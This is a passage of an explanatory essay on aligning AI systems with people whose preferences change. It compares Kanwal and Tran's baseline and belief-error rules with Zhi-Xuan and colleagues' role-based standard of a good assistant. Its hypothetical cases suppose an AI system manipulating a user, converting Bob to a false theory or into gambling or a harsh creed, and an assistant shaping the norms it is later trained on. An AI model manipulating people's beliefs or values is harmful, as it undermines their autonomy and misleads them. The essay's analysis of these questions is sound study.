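The choice of baseline can separate the two cases where the thresholds can't. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. If Diana's baseline is a human trainer who would nudge her at every step, nudging her has a divergence of zero and leaving her on the couch uses 10 points of budget. With inaction as Bob's baseline, the rule treats the two cases differently, but only because the designer had already decided that trainers should push people and feeds shouldn't. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their thresholds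 and baselines are value judgments, and they say a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

Their rule on factual beliefs better distinguishes Bob from Diana. Under this rule, the expected error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences must never increase. Suppose natural Bob gives a false theory a 5% chance of being true, and influenced Bob gives it 90%. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.81, so the rule prohibits converting him. By contrast, the system could nudge Diana without misleading her about anything. But the rule covers only factual error, so it would still allow a system to draw Bob into gambling or a harsh political creed as long as his beliefs became no less accurate.

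### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and having a preference doesn't show that it deserves support. They think averaging over a person's selves doesn't solve this, because it raises hard questions about how to weight each self and overlooks the practical unity of a person's life. They propose aligning a system with the standards appropriate to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant for a general-purpose assistant.

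Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar. When raters compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they judge how well the answers meet a standard and don't usually report what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider a single numerical reward reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

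On this view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person choose well without claiming to know which option is best. It lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse a request to harm them.

Roles help explain why the two cases seem so different. We expect a personal trainer to push a client who would rather stay on the couch, within limits the client has accepted, but we don't think a news service should make its readers believe conspiracy theories, even if they would approve afterwards. An assistant without a fixed role could ask Diana on a good day what it should do on her tired evenings, and ask her again later whether the arrangement still suits her.

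This approach gives designers a practical way to start, because people often agree about good assistance even when they disagree about what makes a life go well. But requiring that values change only in acceptable ways doesn't settle which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to set the standards through agreement among the people affected. Those standards can change too, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could help change them, for example by making constant encouragement seem normal. A developer who trains on people's current judgments of good assistance would then be using standards that earlier versions of the assistant had helped form.
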